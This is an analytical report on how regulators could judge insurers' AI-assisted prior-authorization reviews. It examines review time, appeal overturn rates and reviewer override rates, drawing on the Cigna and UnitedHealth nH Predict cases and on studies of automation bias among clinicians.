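Measured review time depends on when the clock starts and stops. Suppose a reviewer opens the file of the woman with the new hip at 9:00. She reads the therapy notes for four minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard, then takes a ten-minute phone call about another patient. At 9:14 she returns to the file, types her decision for two minutes and signs it, having spent six minutes in total on the case.

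| How the software logs time | Time recorded |
|---|---|
| From opening the file to signing the decision | 16 minutes |
| Active use, pausing after 1 minute without input | 3 minutes |
| Active use, pausing after 5 minutes without input | 7 minutes |

None of these times is correct. Counting all the time the file is open includes the phone call, which wasn't part of the review. A short idle cut-off misses most of the reading, the most important part of this review, and a long one includes some of the time she was away. If she had phoned the surgeon to ask how the patient was managing on stairs, the call would have been part of the review, and the full 16 minutes would have been correct. A physician can also get around an idle cut-off by clicking occasionally.

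Batches create a bigger problem. If a doctor selects 50 claims and signs them all 10 seconds later, the software could record 10 seconds for each claim, because each was on the screen for that long, or it could divide the 10 seconds by 50 and record 0.2 seconds each. The first method makes the doctor look 50 times slower than the second. Similarly, if a reviewer leaves six files open for an hour, the log may record six hours of work. An auditor can catch this overcounting by comparing a reviewer's total logged time with the hours she worked.

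A usable figure for review time per case needs stated rules for handling idle time and for dividing shared time between cases. It should also count only the time of the person who makes the decision. If a nurse spends 20 minutes preparing a file and the physician signs it in 15 seconds, the nurse's work may well improve the decision, but the physician's review time is still 15 seconds.

Review time is also easy to confuse with turnaround time, which runs from the submission of a request to the insurer's decision. If a request arrives on Monday morning and is answered on Thursday morning, the turnaround time is 72 hours, but the reviewer may have spent 40 minutes on the file, or two seconds. Turnaround time matters to a patient waiting in a hospital bed, and it is the figure insurers publish, but it only sets an upper limit on review time. A very low limit is informative. If a plan issues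 a medical-necessity denial four seconds after the request arrives, nobody can have read much of the record.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a reviewer decides 1,000 cases, spending 2 seconds on each of 950 cases and 20 minutes on each of the other 50. Her mean time is about 62 seconds per case. The insurer could truthfully report that she spends an average of about a minute on each case, although she spent 2 seconds on 95% of them.

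The median, the time spent on the middle case when all are ranked by review time, is 2 seconds. This describes the typical patient's experience much better, but it can also mislead. If the reviewer spent six minutes on 51% of cases and 2 seconds on the other 49%, the median would be six minutes and would not show that nearly half the cases got only 2 seconds. A regulator needs the distribution, for example the share of denials decided in under 10 seconds, under a minute and under five minutes. It needs these shares separately for different kinds of care, because otherwise they would depend largely on how many simple cases an insurer had.

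A very low mean review time is enough to show that few reviews were long, because review times can't be negative. If the 1.2-second mean in the Cigna case is roughly right, the doctors spent about 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, on 300,000 claims. However that time was divided, at most about 6,000 claims, or 2%, could have had a full minute, so almost none got a careful reading. A high mean, however, doesn't show that most claims were read carefully.

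### What a short time can rule out

Brysbaert (2019) calculated from earlier studies that adults read English non-fiction at an average of about 240 words a minute (*How many words do we read per minute?*). At that speed, a 1,500-word record takes six and a quarter minutes to read. A reviewer who denies the request after 40 seconds almost certainly did not read the whole record, because that would require reading 2,250 words a minute.

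She could still have read about 160 words of it, and those might have been the words that mattered. Experienced physicians know where to look in a chart, and many pages of a hospital record repeat each other. A short review time therefore rules out a full reading, but it rules out an adequate one only if the decision depended on more than the physician could have read in that time. The eye doctor who spent 25 seconds on a surgeon's note and a vision test could have read everything the decision depended on.

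Short review times can help identify some of the worst reviews, but a long review time doesn't show that a review was good. A physician who spent 40 minutes looking for reasons to confirm a denial would pass any minimum-time test, as would one who opened the file and left it unread.

Auditors can learn more from review time when they compare it with the length and difficulty of the file. A reviewer who reads the records should usually take longer over 30 pages than over two. If she spends about the same time on both, the file's contents probably have little effect on how she works, even if her average time seems reasonable. The comparison works best within one kind of case, since a short file about a rare disease may need more thought than a long one about a routine knee operation.

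### When speed is legitimate

Cigna defends PxDx partly by justifying its speed. In the scheduling report, it says medical directors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies already based on the scientific literature. This argument has some merit. A doctor does not need to research vitamin D testing for every claim, and if a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, the procedure and diagnosis codes may be all she needs.

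The opening case in ProPublica's article shows the limits of this defense. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified. The codes may have supported the first denial, but they were not enough to decide the case.

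Cigna says its medical directors "can and would overturn" denials if patients supplied information on appeal that showed the test was necessary. If so, facts outside the claim, which the first reviewer did not have, could change the decision. Cigna could fairly answer that a doctor's office can submit a fuller set of codes, and that no insurer can consider information it never received. But the problem is then more a lack of information than a lack of time. A medical director who spent ten minutes on van Terheyden's two codes would have been no better able to find the error.

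A good case summary lets a reviewer decide well in much less time, and she shouldn't be penalized for that. But an incomplete summary saves just as much time, so a fall in review times after an insurer introduces summaries doesn't show whether they are good or incomplete.

### Should there be a minimum?

Requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each denial, the obvious response to the Cigna case, could lead them to let the time pass without reviewing more carefully. Researchers have studied a similar rule for colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the patient's colon and looks for growths while withdrawing it. A doctor who withdraws the camera too fast may miss some.

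*Colonoscopic Withdrawal Times and Adenoma Detection during Screening Colonoscopy* (Barclay et al., 2006) compared 12 gastroenterologists in one practice. The average time they spent withdrawing the scope ranged from about 3 to 17 minutes. Those who averaged at least six minutes found growths that can become cancer in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. The researchers measured time only in procedures where the doctor removed nothing, because removing a growth takes time. Anyone studying insurance reviewers would need a similar precaution, because a reviewer who overrides the software may spend extra minutes writing up her reasons.

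The difference between the doctors was large, but that does not show that the extra minutes caused it, because careful doctors may simply be slower. *Effect of Institution-Wide Policy of Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time ≥7 Minutes on Polyp Detection* (Sawhney and colleagues, 2008) examined what happened when an institution told its doctors to take at least seven minutes. Compliance rose from 65% to nearly 100% over almost 24,000 procedures, but the doctors found no more growths than before.

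Other results are more encouraging. Barclay and colleagues (2008) had doctors spend at least eight minutes inspecting the colon, used a timer to pace them through each part, and taught them better inspection techniques. Detection rose from 23.5% to 34.7%, but the time and technique changed together, so their effects can't be separated. In a randomized trial by Zhao and colleagues (2022), doctors found such growths in 36.6% of patients assigned to a nine-minute withdrawal and 27.1% of those assigned to six minutes. Extra time can evidently help when doctors use it to look. The institution in Sawhney's study may have seen no benefit because most of its procedures already met the standard, or because the others became slower without becoming more thorough.

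A minimum time is also easier to set for colonoscopy, because colons are roughly similar in length, whereas an insurer's files range from one page to hundreds. Five minutes would be too long for the eyelid surgery and probably too short for the nursing-facility stay. Colonoscopy researchers could also compare withdrawal time with the number of growths found. No published study seems to have compared insurance reviewers' times with their catch rates, so any particular minimum for them would be a guess.

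Apart from any effect on the quality of review, a minimum review time would make some denials cost more than they save. ProPublica reports that processing a denial in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a medical director, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. The nerve-test denials were expected to save about $135 each. If Cigna had to review each of those claims properly, it would lose money by denying them and would probably go back to paying. Patients would benefit, but premiums would have to cover the cost, including for unnecessary tests. A legislature might reasonably want that result, but it would be deciding which claims are worth contesting as well as how carefully doctors review them.

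Using review time to choose which cases to inspect seems more defensible. A regulator could flag denials where the reviewer would have had to read the file impossibly fast, then have a clinician check whether the decision really depended on so little of it. The eye doctor would pass that check, but a reviewer who had skipped the therapy notes would not. A regulator could also ban batch signatures on medical-necessity denials and require a separate decision on each one. That would not ensure that anyone read the file, but it would have prohibited the practice Cigna's former doctors described, without requiring agreement on how long a review should take.

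## What can overturn rates on appeal show?

Review time describes how a reviewer worked but doesn't show whether the denial was right. An appeal brings a second decision on the same case, which is why critics of insurers so often cite the overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that the insurer or an outside body fully or partly reverses. In Medicare Advantage the rate is very high, but that alone is not enough to conclude that most denials are wrong or that nobody reviewed them properly.

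### The published figures

A 2024 federal rule requires insurers in several public programs to post prior authorization figures on their websites every year, with the first set, for 2025, due by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects these figures from the largest insurers in three markets: Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own coverage under the Affordable Care Act. The overturn rates are for standard (non-urgent) requests.

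| Market | Overturn rate, 2025 | Lowest insurer | Highest insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Kaiser Permanente, 40% | Centene, over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 47% | CVS, 22% | UnitedHealth Group, 81% |
| Federal Marketplace | 43% | Health Care Service Corporation, 16% | Centene, 54% |

Seven months earlier, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reported a higher overturn rate for Medicare Advantage. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. The overturn rate had been above 80% every year since 2019.

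The overturn rates of 80.7% for 2024 and 67% for 2025 can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure comes from data that all Medicare Advantage insurers submit to CMS and covers appeals to the insurer itself. The 2025 figure covers six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests and prescription drugs. CMS guidance also tells insurers to count every level of appeal in the 2025 figure, including external review. KFF notes that CMS seems to have added this guidance only in early 2026, so some insurers may have counted differently.

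KFF also calculated the average differently in the two years. For 2024, it had the number of appeals at each insurer and could pool them. For 2025, insurers were only required to post percentages, so KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 10,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, while the other receives 100 and reverses half. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of almost 90%, but weighting by membership gives 70%. Kaiser is like the second insurer, with few requests per member and hardly any appeals, so the new method probably gives its low rate much more influence. Without the number of appeals, nobody outside the insurers can work out how much of the gap this explains.

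### Most denials never reach an appeal

The 2024 figures are more useful here because they include the share of denials that patients appealed. Patients appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million denials. Insurers reversed about 380,000 of these and upheld about 90,000. If we generously assume that insurers decided every appeal correctly, the reversed denials were wrongful and the upheld ones were correct. Nobody re-examined the other 3.6 million or so.

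If all 3.6 million unappealed denials were correct, only the reversed denials were wrongful, which is 9.3% of the total (11.5% × 80.7%). If all 3.6 million were wrongful, only the upheld denials were correct, which is 2.2% of the total, so 97.8% were wrongful. The appeal figures are consistent with any wrongful denial rate from 9.3% to 97.8%.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrongful | Share of all denials that were wrongful |
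|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 53.5% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| All | 97.8% |

Anyone who cites the overturn rate as the share of denials that were wrong assumes the fourth row, in which the denials that patients accepted were wrongful as often as those they appealed. That could be true, but the appeal data provide no evidence for it.

The gap between the lowest and highest possible answers always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, it was 88.5 percentage points. At Kaiser, where patients appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won 51% of the time, the range is 0.8% to 99.2%. Kaiser had the lowest overturn rate of the insurers KFF examined, but that is weak evidence that its denials were the most accurate. KFF calls Kaiser atypical because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its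 doctors and its plan may settle more disagreements before an appeal.

Knowing which denials people choose to appeal would help us interpret overturn rates. The American Medical Association's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren't there more?* reports physicians' reasons for letting denials stand. Of those asked, 62% said past experience led them to expect an appeal to fail. Some were presumably dropping weak cases, which would make unappealed denials correct more often than appealed ones. But 48% said the patient's care could not wait, and 48% said they lacked the staff or time, reasons that have little to do with whether the denial was right.

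According to UMass Amherst, health policy researcher Michal Horný and his colleagues also found that people with higher incomes are more likely to get a denied claim reversed. Mello and her colleagues, as summarized by Stanford Health Policy, say that confusing letters discourage appeals. The overturn rate may therefore be especially likely to miss wrongful denials of poor patients' claims when the letters are confusing.

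The overturn rate can also change while the quality of denials stays the same. Mello and her colleagues mention AI tools that flag the denials most likely to be overturned, and others that can draft an appeal. If doctors used the flagging tools to appeal only the denials they were sure to get overturned, the rate would rise. If the drafting tools made appeals almost effortless, doctors would appeal more of the doubtful cases and the rate would probably fall.

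### Why insurers reverse themselves

The calculation assumed that reversed denials were wrongful, but insurers also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to error. Suppose the woman with the new hip appeals after her plan denies her nursing-facility stay, and the plan then approves it.

| What led to the reversal | Was the denial wrongful? | What it implies about the first review |
|---|---|---|
| Another physician read the same notes differently | Probably | The reviewer missed something, or the case was close |
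| The hospital sent therapy notes it had left out | Yes, if the notes show that she qualified | The reviewer lacked information and may not have asked for it |
| She fell again after the denial | Not necessarily | Little |
| The plan loosened its criteria | Not under the old criteria | Little |
| The plan did not want to defend the case before an outside body | Unknown | Little |

Missing documents are probably a common reason that denials are overturned, a possibility KFF raises in both of its analyses. Appeals can also add a lot to the file. *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy*, which advises doctors on denials of a form of radiation treatment for cancer, recommends that they tailor appeals to the patient and include relevant literature and authoritative support. The person who decides such an appeal has a different file from the person who issued the denial.

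Whether a denial is wrongful depends on the full medical record. If the therapy notes existed but the hospital never sent them, the denial can be wrongful even though the reviewer made sensible use of everything she had, because the patient still went without care that her plan covers. The remedy would be to have reviewers ask for missing notes, as more skepticism toward the software would not have helped.

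The incentive to avoid outside review applies only in some markets. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent review entity, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or the Marketplace. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage plans a reason to look closely at their denials on the first appeal, which may help explain their higher overturn rate.

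If so, a higher overturn rate in one market partly reflects more careful review of appeals, not more mistaken denials. A plan that rereads its denials carefully will find more of its errors and have a higher overturn rate than a plan that upholds everything. Plans may also sometimes give way because defending a denial costs more than paying for the care, and such a reversal would be weak evidence of an error. None of the published figures separates these reversals from those that correct errors.

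Partial reversals also make the rate harder to interpret. KFF's 80.7% includes them, so a plan that denied 14 therapy sessions and then approved 10 of them on appeal would count as having overturned its denial. The plan might have been correcting a mistake or just compromising.

An upheld denial doesn't reliably show that the insurer was right, either. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test before an outside reviewer found the test justified. Because appeal decisions can be wrong in both directions, the 9.3% minimum and 97.8% maximum are not firm.

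### The "90% error rate"

A widely repeated figure about insurers' AI depends on this inference. In 2023 two families sued UnitedHealth over its length-of-care tool, nH Predict. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate".

Thirty-seven paragraphs later, the plaintiffs give the basis for the figure, alleging that internal appeals and hearings before administrative law judges reverse more than 90% of denials. They cite no source and plead this "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but do not know it firsthand. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the allegation and adds that appeals reverse over 80% of prior authorization denials. KFF found about the same 80% rate for all Medicare Advantage insurers and all services, so it may reflect little about nH Predict in particular.

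If the 90% is exactly right as a reversal rate and only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as the complaint also alleges, then appeals have shown 0.18% of denials to be wrongful and 0.02% to be correct, with the other 99.8% unknown. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because the complaint takes it from a KFF brief on Marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. At the 2024 appeal rate of 11.5%, the share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

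Even a reliable rate of wrongful denials would not show how often nH Predict is wrong. Measuring that would require comparing its estimates with the care patients turned out to need, including all the patients who went home on the predicted day and had nothing to appeal. The plaintiffs also cite the reversals as evidence both that the model is inaccurate and that no human properly reviewed its output. If reviewers did use their own judgment, some of the errors were theirs. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth company that created the tool, told Bloomberg Law that the suit had no merit and that the model was not used for coverage determinations, according to The Hospitalist.

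None of this shows the model is accurate. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility after about three weeks of coverage, and the complaint alleges it did not review his physical therapist's notes. He appealed and lost. His case therefore counts as an upheld denial in an overturn rate, and if his family is right about what happened, the rate understates the problem.

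The plaintiffs had little better evidence when they filed, because UnitedHealth does not publish the tool's accuracy. They may get better evidence from the company's internal records. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment. The two sides were still arguing over which defenses UnitedHealth could raise that August, when the families filed the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

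### Internal appeals and external review

The second reviewer in an internal appeal works for the same company as the first, applies the same criteria, and may see the same summary of the record. An insurer's decision to uphold its own denial is therefore weak evidence that the denial was correct. A reversal is stronger evidence that it was wrong, because reversals usually cost the insurer money, though the other explanations above may still apply.

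External reviewers have no stake in the insurer's costs, so their decisions are better evidence about a single case. But few cases reach them. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* covers claims for care that patients had already received. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Only about 4% of the upheld denials then went to external review, at least 5,881 cases in all, each from a patient who chose to continue after losing twice.

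The fullest recent picture of such cases comes from a 2026 research letter by Rahim and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They describe it as a case series, which means it has no comparison group. According to Clark (2026), in *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*, they analyzed 51,394 external appeals in New York that closed between May 31, 2019, and December 10, 2025. Reviewers overturned 46.7% of the denials, and the share rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025.

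This figure covers only appeals that went to external review, so it isn't comparable with KFF's 80.7%. Healthcare Dive described it as the share of denials overturned after patients or their doctors appealed, which could be misread as covering all appeals. The researchers suggest that the rising numbers may mean "upstream oversight may not be functioning as intended". They may be right, but the study doesn't have data on the full set of denials that insurers issued in the state, so it can't show whether the numbers rose because denials got worse or because patients got better at choosing which to appeal.

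Appeals also grew less than the annual counts suggest. Clark gives the volume as 4,128 in 2019 and 9,805 in 2025, which is more than double. But if the 2019 count begins on May 31, when the data do, it covers only seven months, and the number of appeals per day rose by about half.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of the 6,469 home health care denials in the study, but only about 42% of all other denials. The campaign group People's Action (2025) similarly reports that external reviewers in New York overturned 72% of denials in managed long-term care. If such cases became more common over the period, the state's overall rate would have risen even with no change in the overturn rate for any type of care.

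Data from other states show similar overturn rates. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* describes a study of 51,236 external reviews in California, New York, Oregon and Washington from 2019 to 2023, in which reviewers overturned 46% of denials. New York supplied 33,259 of the cases, so the study partly overlaps with the New York evidence above. Pennsylvania's external review process has overturned denials in about 48% of eligible claims since 2024, according to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration's Independent External Review Helps Hundreds of Consumers Receive Health Care*.

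One might expect a rate near one half if mostly close cases got this far. Insurers have an incentive to give way early when they are clearly wrong, and patients tend to give up when the denial is clearly right. The remaining disputes would then split fairly evenly, whatever the quality of the original denials. But this can't be the whole explanation. If reviewers overturn nearly four in five home care denials that insurers have already considered twice, those were probably not all close calls.

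Clark reports that the New York researchers assumed each reversal was the correct decision. One of them, Joseph Dov Bruch, acknowledged that reviewers may have had more information than the insurer. Independent reviewers can also make poorly founded decisions. In an earlier study of urology appeals in New York, described by AUANews, only 15.2% of reviewers cited the American Urological Association's guidelines to justify decisions on medical management. A reviewer may have good reasons without citing a guideline, but those reasons are harder to check.

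Medicare Advantage is a better source of evidence in one respect, because upheld denials go to the independent entity automatically and patients do not have to decide whether to keep appealing. The entity's decisions cover only denials that someone appealed in the first place, but they are not limited to the most persistent patients.

### Overturned denials and missed errors

The overturn rate covers only the denials that reviewers issue. When a reviewer rejects a wrong denial proposed by the software, the patient gets the care and has nothing to appeal, so the rate omits the errors that reviewers catch. Even if every patient appealed and every appeal were decided correctly, the rate would not measure how well reviewers check the software.

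In the table, two imaginary plans each receive 1,000 AI-proposed denials. The reviewers at Plan A reject three quarters of the wrong proposals and none of the correct ones, while those at Plan B sign everything.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers stop | 300 | 0 |
| Denials issued | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 100 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 14% | 10% |

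Plan B has the lower overturn rate because its software makes fewer mistakes, even though nobody there reviews the proposed denials. Patients might reasonably care more about the number of wrongful denials, which is the same at both plans. But a regulator enforcing a law that requires human review would wrongly conclude from the last row that Plan B has the better review.

### Breakdowns that would make the rate useful

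Insurers could make overturn rates much more informative by also publishing the number of denials and appeals. As KFF points out, an insurer that reports overturning 0% of its denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The rates also need separating by service. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services, appeals in 2022 succeeded 63.9% of the time for medical equipment, 26.3% for ambulance transport and 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services, according to KFF. An insurer with many equipment requests could have a much higher overall rate than one with few, even if the two were equally accurate on every service. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports that external reviewers overturned nearly one third of denials for genetic testing in cancer, well below the rate for all services.

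The ranking of insurers by overturn rate can even reverse from one type of service to another. *Variation in medical claim denials* compares Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and commercial insurers. Medicare Advantage had the highest overturn rate for professional services, at 60.8%, and the lowest for inpatient care, at 58.5%. People also use the term "overturn rate" loosely. The paper's figures are consistent only if it means the share of all initial denials that payers later reversed, not the share of appealed denials. Two studies can therefore report overturn rates of about 60% but measure very different things.

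Breaking down overturn rates by the reason for denial would separate medical necessity denials from the rest. Lack of medical necessity accounted for only 5% of denied Marketplace claims in 2024, according to KFF. An overturn rate that combines these denials with those for missing referrals and excluded services mostly reflects paperwork and coverage rules. Insurers should also record whether software proposed each denial, since none of the overturn rates above separates out AI-proposed denials.

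The most useful addition to overturn rates would be a record of what changed between each denial and its reversal. The person deciding the appeal could note whether the file contained anything the first reviewer had not seen, and whether that material existed at the time of the denial. If most reversals followed newly submitted records, the insurer should improve how it collects records. The first reviews would look much worse if most reversals relied on the same documents and criteria.

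Overturn rates for individual reviewers would help locate the problem, but each reviewer often has too few appeals. If a reviewer issues 1,000 denials a year and patients appeal 11.5% of them, she has 115 appeals. With a true overturn rate of about 80%, chance could easily move her measured rate by seven points in either direction. If she issues 100 denials, she has only 11 or 12 appeals, and the rate is close to useless. Reviewers also need similar cases for a fair comparison, because one may look careless only because she reviews home care.

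No breakdown of appeals can show whether the denials that nobody appealed were correct. That requires checking a random sample of them against the full record, as the inspector general has done with a sample of Medicare Advantage denials. A sample of a few hundred would narrow the 88.5-point range to about ten points.

Until then, a reversal is most useful as a reason to examine that one file. If an outside physician overturns an AI-proposed denial using the same documents and criteria as the first reviewer, a regulator can ask the insurer how long the first reviewer spent on the case and which documents she opened.

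## What does it show when reviewers rarely disagree with the software?

An appeal tests only the denials that reviewers issue. To learn how reviewers treat the software's proposals, a regulator can measure the override rate, which is the share of AI-proposed denials that reviewers reject. As Schwarcz notes, a low rate is consistent with both accurate software and reviewers who have stopped disagreeing with it, and these can have very different consequences for patients.

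### Two insurers with the same rate

Three quantities determine the override rate. Let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop) and f the false-override rate (the share of correct proposals that reviewers reject). Overrides that catch an error make up w·c of all proposals, and mistaken overrides make up (1 − w)·f. So:

override rate = w·c + (1 − w)·f

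The table applies this to two imaginary insurers, each with 10,000 AI-proposed denials.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are wrong (w) | 2% | 20% |
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 10% |
| False-override rate (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong proposals | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers stop | 180 | 200 |
| Correct proposals that reviewers reject | 98 | 80 |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
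| Denials issued | 9,722 | 9,720 |
| Wrongful denials issued | 20 | 1,800 |
| Share of issued denials that are wrongful | 0.2% | 18.5% |

Insurer A has accurate software and attentive reviewers, while Insurer B has poor software and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. Their override rates are indistinguishable, even though a denial from B is about 90 times as likely to be wrongful as one from A.

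To tell whether reviewers rarely disagree because the software is accurate or because they miss its errors, a regulator needs an independent estimate of w, the share of proposed denials that are wrong. This could come, for example, from clinicians who decide a random sample of the proposals without seeing what the software recommended. The sample has to include proposals that reviewers overrode, because a sample of issued denials would leave out every error the reviewers caught and make the software look more accurate than it is.

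An estimate of w, the share of proposals the software gets wrong, makes the override rate much more useful. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of proposals they override, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by w. At Insurer B that is 2.8% divided by 20%, or 14%, even if every override was justified. At Insurer A the same calculation sets no limit, since reviewers there override more proposals than the software gets wrong. An override rate far below the software's error rate means that most of the errors reach patients.

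Raising the override rate would not necessarily help those patients. If Insurer B's reviewers began rejecting one correct proposal in ten, the override rate would rise to 10%, but B would still issue the same 1,800 wrongful denials.

### Which decisions count as overrides?

AI-proposed denials include requests that only failed the test for automatic approval. The software didn't recommend denying these, so a physician who approves one hasn't contradicted it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests fail the test and physicians approve 200 of them, an override rate of 67%. The insurer then makes the test stricter, so another 100 requests fail, and physicians approve 90 of those. The override rate rises to 72.5%, although no physician has become more independent. For the override rate to mean much, insurers would have to report these requests separately from those the software recommended denying.

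The override rate also depends on the staff who see a case before the physician does. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth company behind nH Predict, has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. The coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but must refer doubtful cases to a medical director. When a coordinator disagrees with the software and approves more days, no physician sees the case. A low override rate among physicians could mean that coordinators had already removed the obvious errors, or that coordinators follow the software and physicians follow the coordinators.

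When the software predicts a number, someone also has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. For example, the software might predict a 14-day stay and the reviewer might allow 16 days.

### What the rate can reveal anyway

Even without an estimate of w, some patterns are hard to explain innocently. Suppose a reviewer decides 1,000 AI-proposed denials and overrides none. If she had a 0.3% chance of overriding each one, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so her true rate is probably lower. If even 5% of the proposals were wrong, she would be catching fewer than about 6% of the errors. The insurer's only good defense would be that its software is almost never wrong, and even then zero overrides would be odd, because a physician who forms her own view of close cases should occasionally reject a correct proposal. Zero overrides in 20 cases shows very little, because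 a reviewer at either insurer in the table would have a better than even chance of that result.

Differences between reviewers' override rates are informative if the reviewers handle similar cases, but not if one gets heart cases and the other gets knee cases. If an insurer randomly assigns 1,000 proposed denials to each of two physicians, and one overrides 60 while the other overrides 5, the gap must come from the physicians, because the software was wrong about equally often in both groups. The gap doesn't show which physician is better. If about 50 proposals in each group were wrong, the second physician caught at most 5 of them, and the first overrode about 10 or more correct ones. Patients' chances of having a denial overridden also depended heavily on which physician reviewed their case.

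If the override rate drops from 5% to 1% in the month after managers start ranking reviewers by how often they agree with the software, the ranking is an obvious possible cause. Before attributing the drop to the ranking, an auditor would have to check that the insurer did not update the software, change its coverage rules or start sending reviewers different cases in the same month, since any of these could also change the rate.

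### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Critics who distrust a low override rate usually suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or the evidence points the other way. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military traced the problem to how people divide their attention. Several experiments have since measured automation bias in clinicians.

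In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without advice from a language model. The advice raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. There were few such cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

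Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice that came without a supporting citation but only 35% of wrong advice that came with one. The advice with citations may have differed in other ways too, so the citations may not account for the whole gap. The result is still a concern for utilization review, where a proposed denial will normally cite the coverage criterion that the patient supposedly fails. These physicians had also committed to their own answer first, whereas an insurance reviewer may see the proposal before forming a view.

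A randomized crossover trial in pathology was more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers classed 12 observations as harm from adopting a wrong prediction, about one for every ten wrong predictions. Harm occurred in only 0.2% of all observations, largely because the model was wrong only 2.3% of the time. This resembles Insurer A in the table above.

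The difference may arise because a pathologist can check the prediction against the tissue. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with no advice.

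*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
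|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training protects against automation bias, with the odds of the error about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels. The study used written breast-imaging cases, which are closer to an insurer's file than images are. It included only 20 residents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

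More disagreement with the software isn't necessarily better, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that physicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone. The override formula suggests a possible reason, which is that reviewers make decisions more accurate only if they catch more errors (w·c) than they introduce ((1 − w)·f). At Insurer A, they catch 180 and introduce 98. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewers would catch 90 and introduce 99. The errors they introduced, though, would mainly raise premiums rather than harm patients.

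### Do these results apply to coverage review?

None of these experiments involved insurance reviewers. Unlike a radiologist, who decides what is on an image, a reviewer decides whether a record meets written criteria. Those criteria should make an error easier to spot, at least when the reviewer has the relevant page. She may also have to justify a denial in a letter, which could make her notice that she has no reasons for it, though this check is weaker if software drafts the letter.

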